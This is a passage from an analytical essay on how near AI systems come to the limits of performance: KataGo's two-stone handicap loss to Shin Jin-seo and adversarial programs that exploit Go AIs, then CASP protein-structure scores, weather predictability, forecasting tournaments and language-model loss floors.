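Go players traditionally measure large differences in strength by the number of stones the weaker player needs to make the contest even. The weaker player takes Black and places these stones, two or more, on the board before White's first move. The extra thinking time that brought an old version of Stockfish level with a new one is a similar measure.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 while receiving a two-stone handicap. Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the next two by 4½ and 11½ points. The Korean news report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Shin had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Even so, professionals had fared badly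 against KataGo with two stones before, and most observers expected Shin to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The two stones gave Shin a lead of about 18½ points, which would mean an estimated 99% chance of winning against an equally strong player. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to nearly 800 Elo points. If the effects of handicap and skill add up, Shin's two wins in three games put him about 680 points below KataGo. Three games leave a huge margin of error, from no gap to about 1,200 points.

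That is still less than the program ratings would suggest. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, so the 2022 network could search up to about 50,000 in 20 seconds. At 148 points per doubling, this would put KataGo about 1,600 points above the best human player. This suggests that games between programs exaggerate their lead over people, but the evidence is weak because the additive assumption may be wrong and the newer networks may search more slowly.

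The winning margins can also be used to measure the gap in points per move. In the third game, Shin's lead shrank from 18½ points to 11½ over about 110 of Shin's moves, a net loss of 0.06 points per move relative to KataGo. The net loss in the second game was about 0.1 points per move. Shin may have given up some of these points deliberately, since a player who is ahead can often trade points for safety, and Shin planned to avoid fighting in the final game.

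### How far away is perfect play in Go?

Before there were strong programs, Go players commonly guessed that a top professional would need a handicap of about three stones against God. If that guess were right, and two stones were a fair handicap for a professional against KataGo, the program would be roughly one stone from perfect play.

Even the idea of a perfect handicap player is unclear. White presumably starts from a lost position, like a chess player missing a knight, so every White move loses against perfect play and White can win only if Black makes mistakes. KataGo isn't designed to provoke mistakes, because its search assumes the opponent chooses moves as KataGo would. A program better at provoking human mistakes could probably give larger handicaps without being any closer to perfect play.

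The argument that bounds the best possible chess rating depends on draws, so it doesn't work in Go. A Go program that played almost perfectly might still lose every game to a perfect player by half a point, and its Elo rating would then be arbitrarily far below the perfect player's.

Smaller boards give some evidence of how far Go programs are from perfect play. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network trained specially for 9×9 Go. In fast games it sometimes rated as much as 200 Elo points above KataGo's main networks on that board, so the main networks were at least that far from perfect play when they had little time to search.

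KataGo's developers also publish large books of analysed 9×9 openings. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines considered drawn were still considered drawn after the latest expansion, while the evaluations of some less-studied moves changed sharply. The stable main lines suggest that the best 9×9 play is close to perfect, but they don't prove it, because later analysis could repeat an earlier mistake.

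Where exact answers exist, researchers can count mistakes directly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes an earlier study by Haque and colleagues, who compared the chess program Lc0 with perfect endgame play. Lc0 found more of the best moves with more training and with deeper search. But a small search sometimes replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one, and even the strongest network with a deep search made mistakes in some endgames with only five pieces.

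### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

A program can have a very high rating and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. Wang and colleagues trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so its training did not require it to become good at Go in general.

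The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to end the game early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After researchers blocked this, a new adversary, trained with about 14% of KataGo's compute, found a much deeper weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, and sometimes until the last move.

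This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo ratings rely on the assumption that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones. Rated only on its games against KataGo, the adversary would be about 620 points above KataGo and rank as the strongest Go player in the world, but it would rank below amateurs if rated only on its games against them.

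More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but much less than it does in ordinary games. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million. Between 4,096 and ten million positions, each doubling of search added about 40 Elo points against the adversary, compared with roughly 150 to 240 against other programs. The samples are small, but the difference is large.

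With fair compensation for moving second, a perfect player would score at least 50% against any opponent over games with both colours. KataGo scored 28% against the adversary when searching ten million positions per move, so it was still some way from perfect even with over an hour's computing per move on a home computer. It could be further from perfect than this score shows, because the adversary is only the best opponent the researchers found.

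People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The same method has worked against several other leading programs. Shin's wins in 2026 look different, since in the final game Shin played for territory and kept the position calm.

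### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but an updated version began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

The extra training made KataGo safer against familiar versions of the attack, but Tseng and colleagues still trained an adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary's games to the training data. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found a different weakness, in which an adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. That adversary was trained with 6% of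 KataGo's compute and won 91% of its games with KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

Next, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat a KataGo network and the network then learned to beat the adversary. With enough search, the final network almost always beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it when the network searched 512 positions per move, and training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the network. The new adversary still attacked rings of stones, arranged slightly differently. A person who understands one version of the trick can usually defend against the others, but the networks seemed to learn each version separately.

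The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional level but had the same weakness, which makes self-play the most likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters positions those copies would avoid, so it doesn't learn to judge them.

The defences made attacks less reliable and increased the compute they required, particularly when the defending program searched deeply. Wang and colleagues think that far more training of this kind might make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. A few hundred extra Elo points against ordinary opponents have not been enough so far, and in the tests with new adversaries the attackers needed only a fraction of the defender's compute.

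### Human play since 2016

Human players have also improved, so the best professional is a moving reference point. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare each move with the program's own choice, and measured how much the human choice changed the estimated chance of winning.

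Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often tried moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Part of the improvement may be imitation. Because a program graded the moves, a professional who memorised the openings it rates highly would score higher without necessarily understanding the later stages any better. The grader might also misjudge the same positions as KataGo and so score some mistakes as good moves. Results against a fixed opponent would be a cleaner test. Shin Jin-seo's match can't serve as one, because both the best human players and KataGo had changed since 2016, and there is no comparable two-stone match from that time.

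## Protein structure prediction: when the experiment is the limit

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading a chain's sequence from a gene is inexpensive, but finding its shape in a laboratory can take years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence. Because nobody knows the true shape exactly, predictions are scored against a laboratory measurement, which has errors of its own. Once predictions are about as accurate as the measurement, scores stop rising.

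The main test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. The biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994, according to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve but have not made public. Teams receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit models, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures. Most CASP proteins are harder to predict than a randomly chosen new structure, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out.

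### The GDT_TS score

CASP's best-known score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), uses the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid, or residue. A program lays the model over the measured structure and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

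GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a ten-residue model has errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 3.1 and 5.0 Å. Six residues are within 1 Å, eight within 2 Å, nine within 4 Å and all ten within 8 Å, so the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5. If a better program halves every error, the score rises to 92.5. Halving the errors again gives 97.5, and a third halving gives 100, after which further improvement doesn't change the score.

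A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. The original model in the example would score 62.5 on it. Neither version measures the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and often take part in the protein's chemical reactions. Both also rely on the measured structure being close to the real one. *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* notes that sometimes it isn't.

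### Why 90 counts as experimental accuracy

CASP's organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to experiment. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, give two reasons. Experimental errors make a score of 100 very unlikely, and in earlier contests the trend lines for the best models reached only about 90 even for the easiest proteins, which have close relatives of known structure.

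Treating scores above 90 as on a par with experiment is a rule of thumb, and some crystallographers questioned it from the start. In the mailing-list thread *alpha-Fold 2?* (2020), Frank von Delft asked who had decided this. The best models in 2020 averaged about 95 on the easiest proteins, so 90 can't be a strict maximum.

Still, even a perfect prediction might score below 100. Most structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers crystallize the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Neighbouring molecules in the crystal can push parts of a protein out of their usual position. Daniel Rigden, a CASP assessor, looked at 105 residues in seven proteins where the best models of 2020 disagreed with the experiment, and found that 64 were close to such contacts. The models may be closer than the crystal structure to the protein's shape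 in a living cell.

Suppose crystal packing shifts a tenth of a protein's residues by 5 Å and leaves the rest in place. A perfect model of the free protein would then score (90 + 90 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 92.5.

Many proteins also have loops that move. *Benchmarking the Accuracy of AlphaFold 2 in Loop Structure Prediction* notes that any single structure of a loop, measured or predicted, can represent only one of its many possible shapes.

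Even two crystals of the same protein can give different structures. *Crystal structure of domain of unknown function 507 (DUF507) reveals a new* reports two structures of one protein that differ by 2.4 Å, measured as the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms. A prediction by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was 1.2 Å from one structure and 2.8 Å from the other, mainly because one arm of the protein had rotated. The same prediction would therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which structure it was compared with.

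Larger comparisons suggest that predictions have not quite reached this limit. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystal structures. It also compared 926 pairs of structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| Measure | Prediction and crystal | Two crystal forms |
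|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the X-ray data | 7% | 2% |

The columns cover different proteins, which probably exaggerates the gap. The crystal pairs were all high-resolution structures. Laboratories had solved the structures of the 215 predicted proteins (102 of them in the side-chain rows) by a more laborious method, probably because the usual shortcut had failed. But the difference is large, especially for side chains, which GDT_TS leaves out.

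### From slow gains to AlphaFold 2

Structure prediction plateaued for years, well before it came near any ceiling. One task in the contest was to predict which residues touch each other in the folded protein. Accuracy on the most confident predictions stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, although the number of known sequences grew enormously. It then rose to just under 50% in 2016, as better statistical methods picked out pairs of residues that tend to change together during evolution. In 2018 deep neural networks raised it to about 70%.

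DeepMind's first AlphaFold did best at CASP13, the 2018 contest. The best models of the hardest proteins now scored above 60 on average, and a score above 50 usually means the backbone has the right overall fold.

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020. Its mean was lower, at 88, because it did badly on a few proteins, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. The best model scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and other teams beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored over 80, while the second-best models scored below 60.

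The results were so good that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Cheating became hard to believe after models from the contest helped laboratories solve three difficult structures from their own X-ray data, because there had been no finished structures to copy.

### Compute, method and data

The contest results don't show how much of the jump came from compute. One estimate is a gain of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, but methods and data were changing at the same time. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether DeepMind had used more computing power than a university group could obtain. They thought the other entrants together probably had far more, but it was divided among competing teams.

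The evidence that the method mattered is better. AlphaFold 2 replaced its predecessor's convolutional network, which processes neighbouring data together, with an attention network, which learns what information to combine. It also produced atomic coordinates directly, used built-in facts about protein geometry, and estimated its own error at each residue. Other teams had overtaken the first AlphaFold by 2020, and David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington soon reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's.

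Using more compute on the older physical methods didn't look promising. In the 2020 refinement contest, teams started from an existing model and tried to improve it, often by simulating the forces between atoms. Only four methods improved the models on average, and none improved much more than half of them. The simulations tended to get stuck in slightly wrong shapes, and escaping would have taken an unrealistic amount of compute.

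Data seems to have been essential too. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complex shapes, but the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, has far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins and released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. That year the best deep-learning methods still did no better on RNA than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, consider the shortage of data the most likely reason, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. The stagnation in contact prediction before 2014 suggests that more data wasn't enough without a method that could use it.

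CASP16, in 2024, included something close to an experiment on test-time compute. The MassiveFold team generated about 8,000 predicted structures for each of many targets and gave them to every entrant. Some of the weaker teams improved, but the extra structures did not generally bring predictions closer to the experimental results.

Extra attempts did help with complexes, in which several molecules fit together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the top teams beat the standard AlphaFold programs by generating many more models, choosing better sets of related sequences as input and sometimes modelling only part of a chain. Because the teams combined these changes, the benefit of the additional models alone is uncertain.

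Generating more candidate structures helps only if a system can recognise the good ones. For single chains, choosing by AlphaFold 2's own confidence estimates usually gave a structure within about 0.02 of the best one available, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. General-purpose AI agents are much worse at this. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested agents that write and run their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much less well without it, and they chose between their own attempts barely better than chance.

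### A flat score and harder targets

Scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to the limited accuracy of the experiments. The share of models with an average backbone error below 1 Å didn't rise either, so the coarse cutoffs of GDT_TS don't explain the plateau. But most teams were using some version of AlphaFold, so a weakness common to all versions could also have limited the scores.

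The measured structures seem to be part of the problem. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that predictions agreed less well with structures of poor experimental quality. However, such structures often belong to large or unusual proteins, which are also harder to predict.

The remaining progress came mostly from reducing the number of proteins with very poor models. The best model for every protein had the correct overall fold. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins whose best score was below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 residues. GDT_TS penalizes large proteins because a small bend in the middle of a long chain moves everything beyond it.

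Some errors clearly came from the prediction programs. In one case, researchers had cut a viral protein short, and the remaining end folded back and joined another part of the molecule. Most models showed that end as a straight helix, much as it would probably be in the uncut protein. A few models, including four of the five from one team, got the shape right, so existing methods could predict it.

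Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see "barely any space" for further improvement in predicting the backbones of single proteins. There was still plenty of room for improvement in CASP16's other categories.

| Task in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median best score above 90 |
| Protein complexes | About 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains; leading teams predicted slightly more than half of complexes to high accuracy |
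| RNA with no known relative | Almost all models poor |
| Position of a bound small molecule | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å, mean nearly 2 Å |
| Strength of binding | Rank correlation of 0.42 |
| Proteins and other molecules with several distinct shapes | Partial success on 5 of 10 targets |
| Motion of a flexible link between two protein parts | None of 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of data |

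Predictions of protein complexes had already improved enormously in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold 2 to them. The gain in 2024 was smaller, and part of it may have come from easier targets. Antibodies bound to their antigens remained especially difficult because the two partners have not evolved together, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch. One team had some success by combining AlphaFold with traditional docking, which searches for surfaces that fit together, but its models were still poor for three of the eight targets.

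For small molecules, researchers usually count a prediction as successful if the error is below 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding what to make next would want an error of about 1 Å, which AlphaFold 3 achieved roughly half the time. The targets were also fairly easy because they were well-known drug targets and the archive already held similar compounds.

CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) acknowledges a "performance plateau", and the organisers chose categories for the next contest in which deep learning had not yet succeeded. They asked for predictions of antibody complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, molecules with several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. CASP lists 35 RNA targets for the contest, compared with 31 proteins and protein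 complexes.

The first CASP17 results came out in late November 2026. According to the Xinhua report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, antibody complexes and protein complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and selects the best result. The rankings show that this approach beat its rivals, but they don't measure how close its predicted structures came to experimental ones.

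Coverage also improved in 2026. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an open atlas of ESMFold2 predictions that greatly increases the number of proteins with a predicted structure. Contest scores don't measure this gain because they assess accuracy on only a few dozen proteins.

### People, programs and measurements

Scores in this field level off at the accuracy of laboratory measurement, far above what experts can predict from a sequence. CASP allows a rough comparison with humans, since for much of its history teams that adjusted their models by hand did better than automatic servers. In 2024, the best individual entrant for single proteins was an automatic server, Yang-Server, slightly ahead of AlphaFold 3.

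On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 went from the level of the best rival teams to more than 20 points above it in a single contest, with no sign of slowing near the experts' level. This is only weak evidence about progress beyond the human range, because the rival experts also relied on programs and DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold 2 as an automatic server.

The scores can't show whether returns diminish beyond experimental accuracy, because a model that is more accurate than the measured structure can lose points for correct predictions. Comparing predictions with the raw experimental data avoids this problem. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), researchers record signals from atoms in a dissolved protein, then build a structure that fits the signals. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three CASP14 proteins with such data. For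 two of them, AlphaFold 2's blind predictions fitted the signals at least as well as the laboratories' own structures. For the third, a protein that moves a great deal, the laboratory's structure fitted better.

AlphaFold's predictions look less accurate when checked against X-ray data. Terwilliger and colleagues compared 102 predictions with electron density maps computed from X-ray measurements and found an average correlation of 0.56, against 0.86 for the published structures. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because crystallographers adjust their structures to fit a particular crystal, and AlphaFold had no information about the crystal.

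Predictions have also exposed mistakes in experimental structures. In 2020 a model helped researchers correct a measured structure in which they had matched part of the sequence to the wrong position. In 2024 an assessor used computed models to suggest improvements to three structures from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. Predictions can therefore be more accurate than a measurement in places, even if they are less accurate on average.

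### Effects on biology and drugs

The clearest benefit so far has been to structural biology itself. Crystallographers can often solve a new structure quickly if they start from a model close to it, typically within about 1.5 Å. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test in which starting from AlphaFold predictions worked for 208 of the 215 difficult proteins mentioned above.

A GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an error of roughly 1.5 Å, so the rise from 60 to 90 made many predictions accurate enough for this purpose. A rise from 92 to 95 would matter much less. Other uses need different levels of accuracy. Biologists who compare distantly related proteins can tolerate an error of 1 Å because the structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but a misplaced side chain can mislead someone studying how a drug binds.

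Terwilliger and colleagues checked 733 residues that were specifically discussed in the papers on their proteins. AlphaFold's side-chain positions clearly conflicted with the data for 53 of them (7%), the same rate as for residues in general. The researchers recommend treating predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment. AlphaFold's confidence also varies by species. It is very high for 73% of the residues in the proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*, but for only 36% in human proteins, many of which have regions with no fixed shape.

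Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) credits AlphaFold with speeding up molecular research. The evidence on drugs is thinner. Meng Xiangfei, chief scientist at the Tianjin centre, told Xinhua that the winning team's models had already brought real progress in screening antibody drugs, but Meng helped lead the team and the report gives no figures. Developing a drug commonly takes ten years or more, so approvals could not yet show much about a method from 2020.

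The binding tests at CASP16 suggest that better structures alone will not be enough. A rank correlation of 0.42 means the predictions put the stronger of two binders first about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second round, the organisers gave the teams the measured structures of the compounds bound to their proteins, and the predictions of binding strength did not improve.

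## Weather, world events and text: errors that no system can remove

Unlike a perfect Hex player, a perfect forecaster still makes errors. The best possible forecast for a fair die gives each face a one-in-six chance, and no amount of computing can improve it. Statisticians use the term "irreducible error" for the error that even the best possible predictor makes with the available information.

total error = irreducible error + removable error

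Total error has an irreducible part, or floor, and a part that more compute can reduce. Total error therefore flattens as it nears the floor, even if each increase in compute keeps removing the same share of the remaining reducible error.

Better information can lower the error floor, and in some cases so can more computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) uses "time-bounded entropy" to mean whatever an observer with limited compute cannot predict. For example, a pseudorandom number generator follows a fixed rule, but its output looks random to anyone without the computing power to work out the rule.

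### Weather

The laws of physics govern the weather, but forecasters never know the atmosphere's exact starting state. Small errors in the measured wind or temperature grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average.

If every error in a weather forecast doubled in five days, whatever its size, each halving of the starting error would extend the useful forecast by five days. Each extension would require more effort than the last, but progress would never have to stop. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that tiny errors in the real atmosphere grow fastest, because small motions change faster than large ones. Reducing the starting error would then extend the forecast only up to a fixed limit, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. For example, if the first halving added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, even infinitely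 many halvings would add only ten days.

The familiar two-week limit is slightly older. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that rate. Researchers now run a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the two runs stay similar. In models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds, they stay similar for about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Another study estimated that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Averaging many runs cancels some of the random errors and gives forecasts some skill up to about 23 days.

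Forecasts have approached this limit slowly. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet reported in *Nature* in 2015 that useful forecasts had been getting about one day longer per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Computing power grew exponentially over the same period. The best forecasts are now useful for nine or ten days. At one day per decade, reaching 15 days would take about half a century.

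Machine-learning models have since beaten the best physics-based models on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computation, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). The machine-learning models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather and usually predict 6 to 24 hours ahead at a time, using each prediction as the input for the next.

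These models lack the butterfly effect. Two forecasts that start from nearly identical states drift apart far too slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same fault in four recent models that give probabilities instead of a single forecast.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the fault and the accuracy have the same cause. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns how these motions usually affect large weather systems without reproducing their rapidly growing errors. They tested this with four versions of the Pangu-Weather model. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that predicts one hour at a time had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from the model's own mistakes, since it needs 24 times as many steps to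 cover a day. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, forecasting models trained on complete data were about seven times less accurate than those trained on coarse data.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning model, on past weather, compared its forecasts with what happened, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The average ten-day error fell by 86% across 732 forecasts, and some skill remained after 33 days in a smaller set of forecasts. They conclude that some starting states produce forecasts that stay accurate far beyond two weeks.

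However, nobody could have found those states at the time, because the method uses the weather that came later. The adjustments also seem to compensate for GraphCast's faults, since they reduced errors by at most 21% when the researchers tried them in Pangu-Weather. If GraphCast, like similar models, lacks the butterfly effect, its errors grow too slowly for researchers to learn much from this experiment about the atmosphere's own predictability limit.

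### World events and the Brier score

There are no equations for estimating the lowest possible error on questions about elections, prices and wars. Forecasters answer these questions with probabilities, usually graded with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

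Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions using only two probabilities.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The Brier score is 0.19. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Overall, 40% of the events happened, so resolution is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score of someone who forecasts 40% every time. The total score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.19.

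The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it, but a forecaster with good information can score far below its value of 0.24. If the best use of all available information sorted these events into some with a 90% chance and others with a 10% chance, the best possible score would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Of the forecaster's 0.19, 0.09 would be irreducible, 0.01 would come from poor calibration, and the other 0.09 would come from information the forecaster missed. In real tournaments nobody knows the best possible probabilities, so the split between missed information and irreducible error is unknown.

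Near the floor, large improvements in forecasts hardly change the score. A forecast 10 percentage points from the best possible probability adds 0.01 to the expected score, and one 5 points away adds 0.0025. If the floor is 0.09, halving the error from 10 points to 5 lowers the expected score only from 0.1 to 0.0925.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a continually updated forecasting test on which lower scores are better, while superforecasters scored 0.081. If the superforecasters' score had been the lowest achievable, GPT-4.5's probabilities would typically have been about 14 percentage points from the best possible ones. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

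### Equal skill or a shared floor

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares teams of ten professional forecasters and ten top bots. For yes-or-no questions, its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind, as if they had given 50%, and the professionals 61%, to an event that happened.

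By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points over 99 questions, a statistical tie given the margin of error of 3.6 points either way. Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by only 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, another statistical tie.

The bots may have caught up with the professionals while both still have plenty of room to improve. Or both may be so close to the lowest achievable error that even a much more skilled forecaster could score only slightly better.

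Disagreement between teams can show whether they have reached the floor. For any given information there is only one best probability, so two teams at the floor must give nearly identical forecasts. If they score equally well but often disagree, at least one is some way from the floor, and averaging their forecasts should help. Under the Brier score, the averaged forecast beats the mean of the two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts, which is 0.0225 for forecasts 30 percentage points apart.

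Metaculus's margins of error, which allow a rough version of this test, imply that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question in spring 2026, down from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025. At the spring 2026 difference, averaging the teams' forecasts would have scored only about 0.4 points per question above the mean of their scores, not enough to beat the professionals alone. The two sets of forecasts had become much more alike, as they would if both were near the same error floor.

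Two teams' forecasts would also become more alike if both teams read the same news and made the same mistakes. Market prices raise a similar problem on ForecastBench, which shows forecasters the current price on some questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. The median superforecaster prediction and a bot called Cassi came closest. The price's error may be near the lowest any system can achieve, but a forecaster can also match the price by copying it.

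The tie also holds only between the teams. Nine of the ten professionals earned more total points than any single bot in spring 2026, although some bots lost points by skipping questions. The best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professional team, while groups of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below it.

Neither team could be at the floor if a third forecaster with the same information clearly beat both, or if the bots improved with more compute and no new information. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the bots' method might have stalled above the floor.

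Later tournaments will also help show whether the bots have reached an error floor. They gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only about 1 more point by the summer. This slowdown is consistent with a floor, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out continued improvement. With a typical difference of 18 points per question, detecting a one-point lead would take about 1,200 questions.

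AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before. In the spring Cup, a simple bot run by Metaculus had come 33rd of 1,130. The winners were clearly strong, but one contest isn't enough to tell how far they are from the lowest error any forecaster could achieve. If many entrants are close to that limit, luck largely decides who comes first.

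### Text

Language models have a floor on their error for a similar reason. Raschka gives the example of a text containing the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on "chocolate" is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word, and its overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the text. Even a perfect model might give "chocolate" only 2%, for a loss of 3.9, because people like many things and no amount of training would reveal what this particular writer likes.

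Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of more than 400 models with the formula

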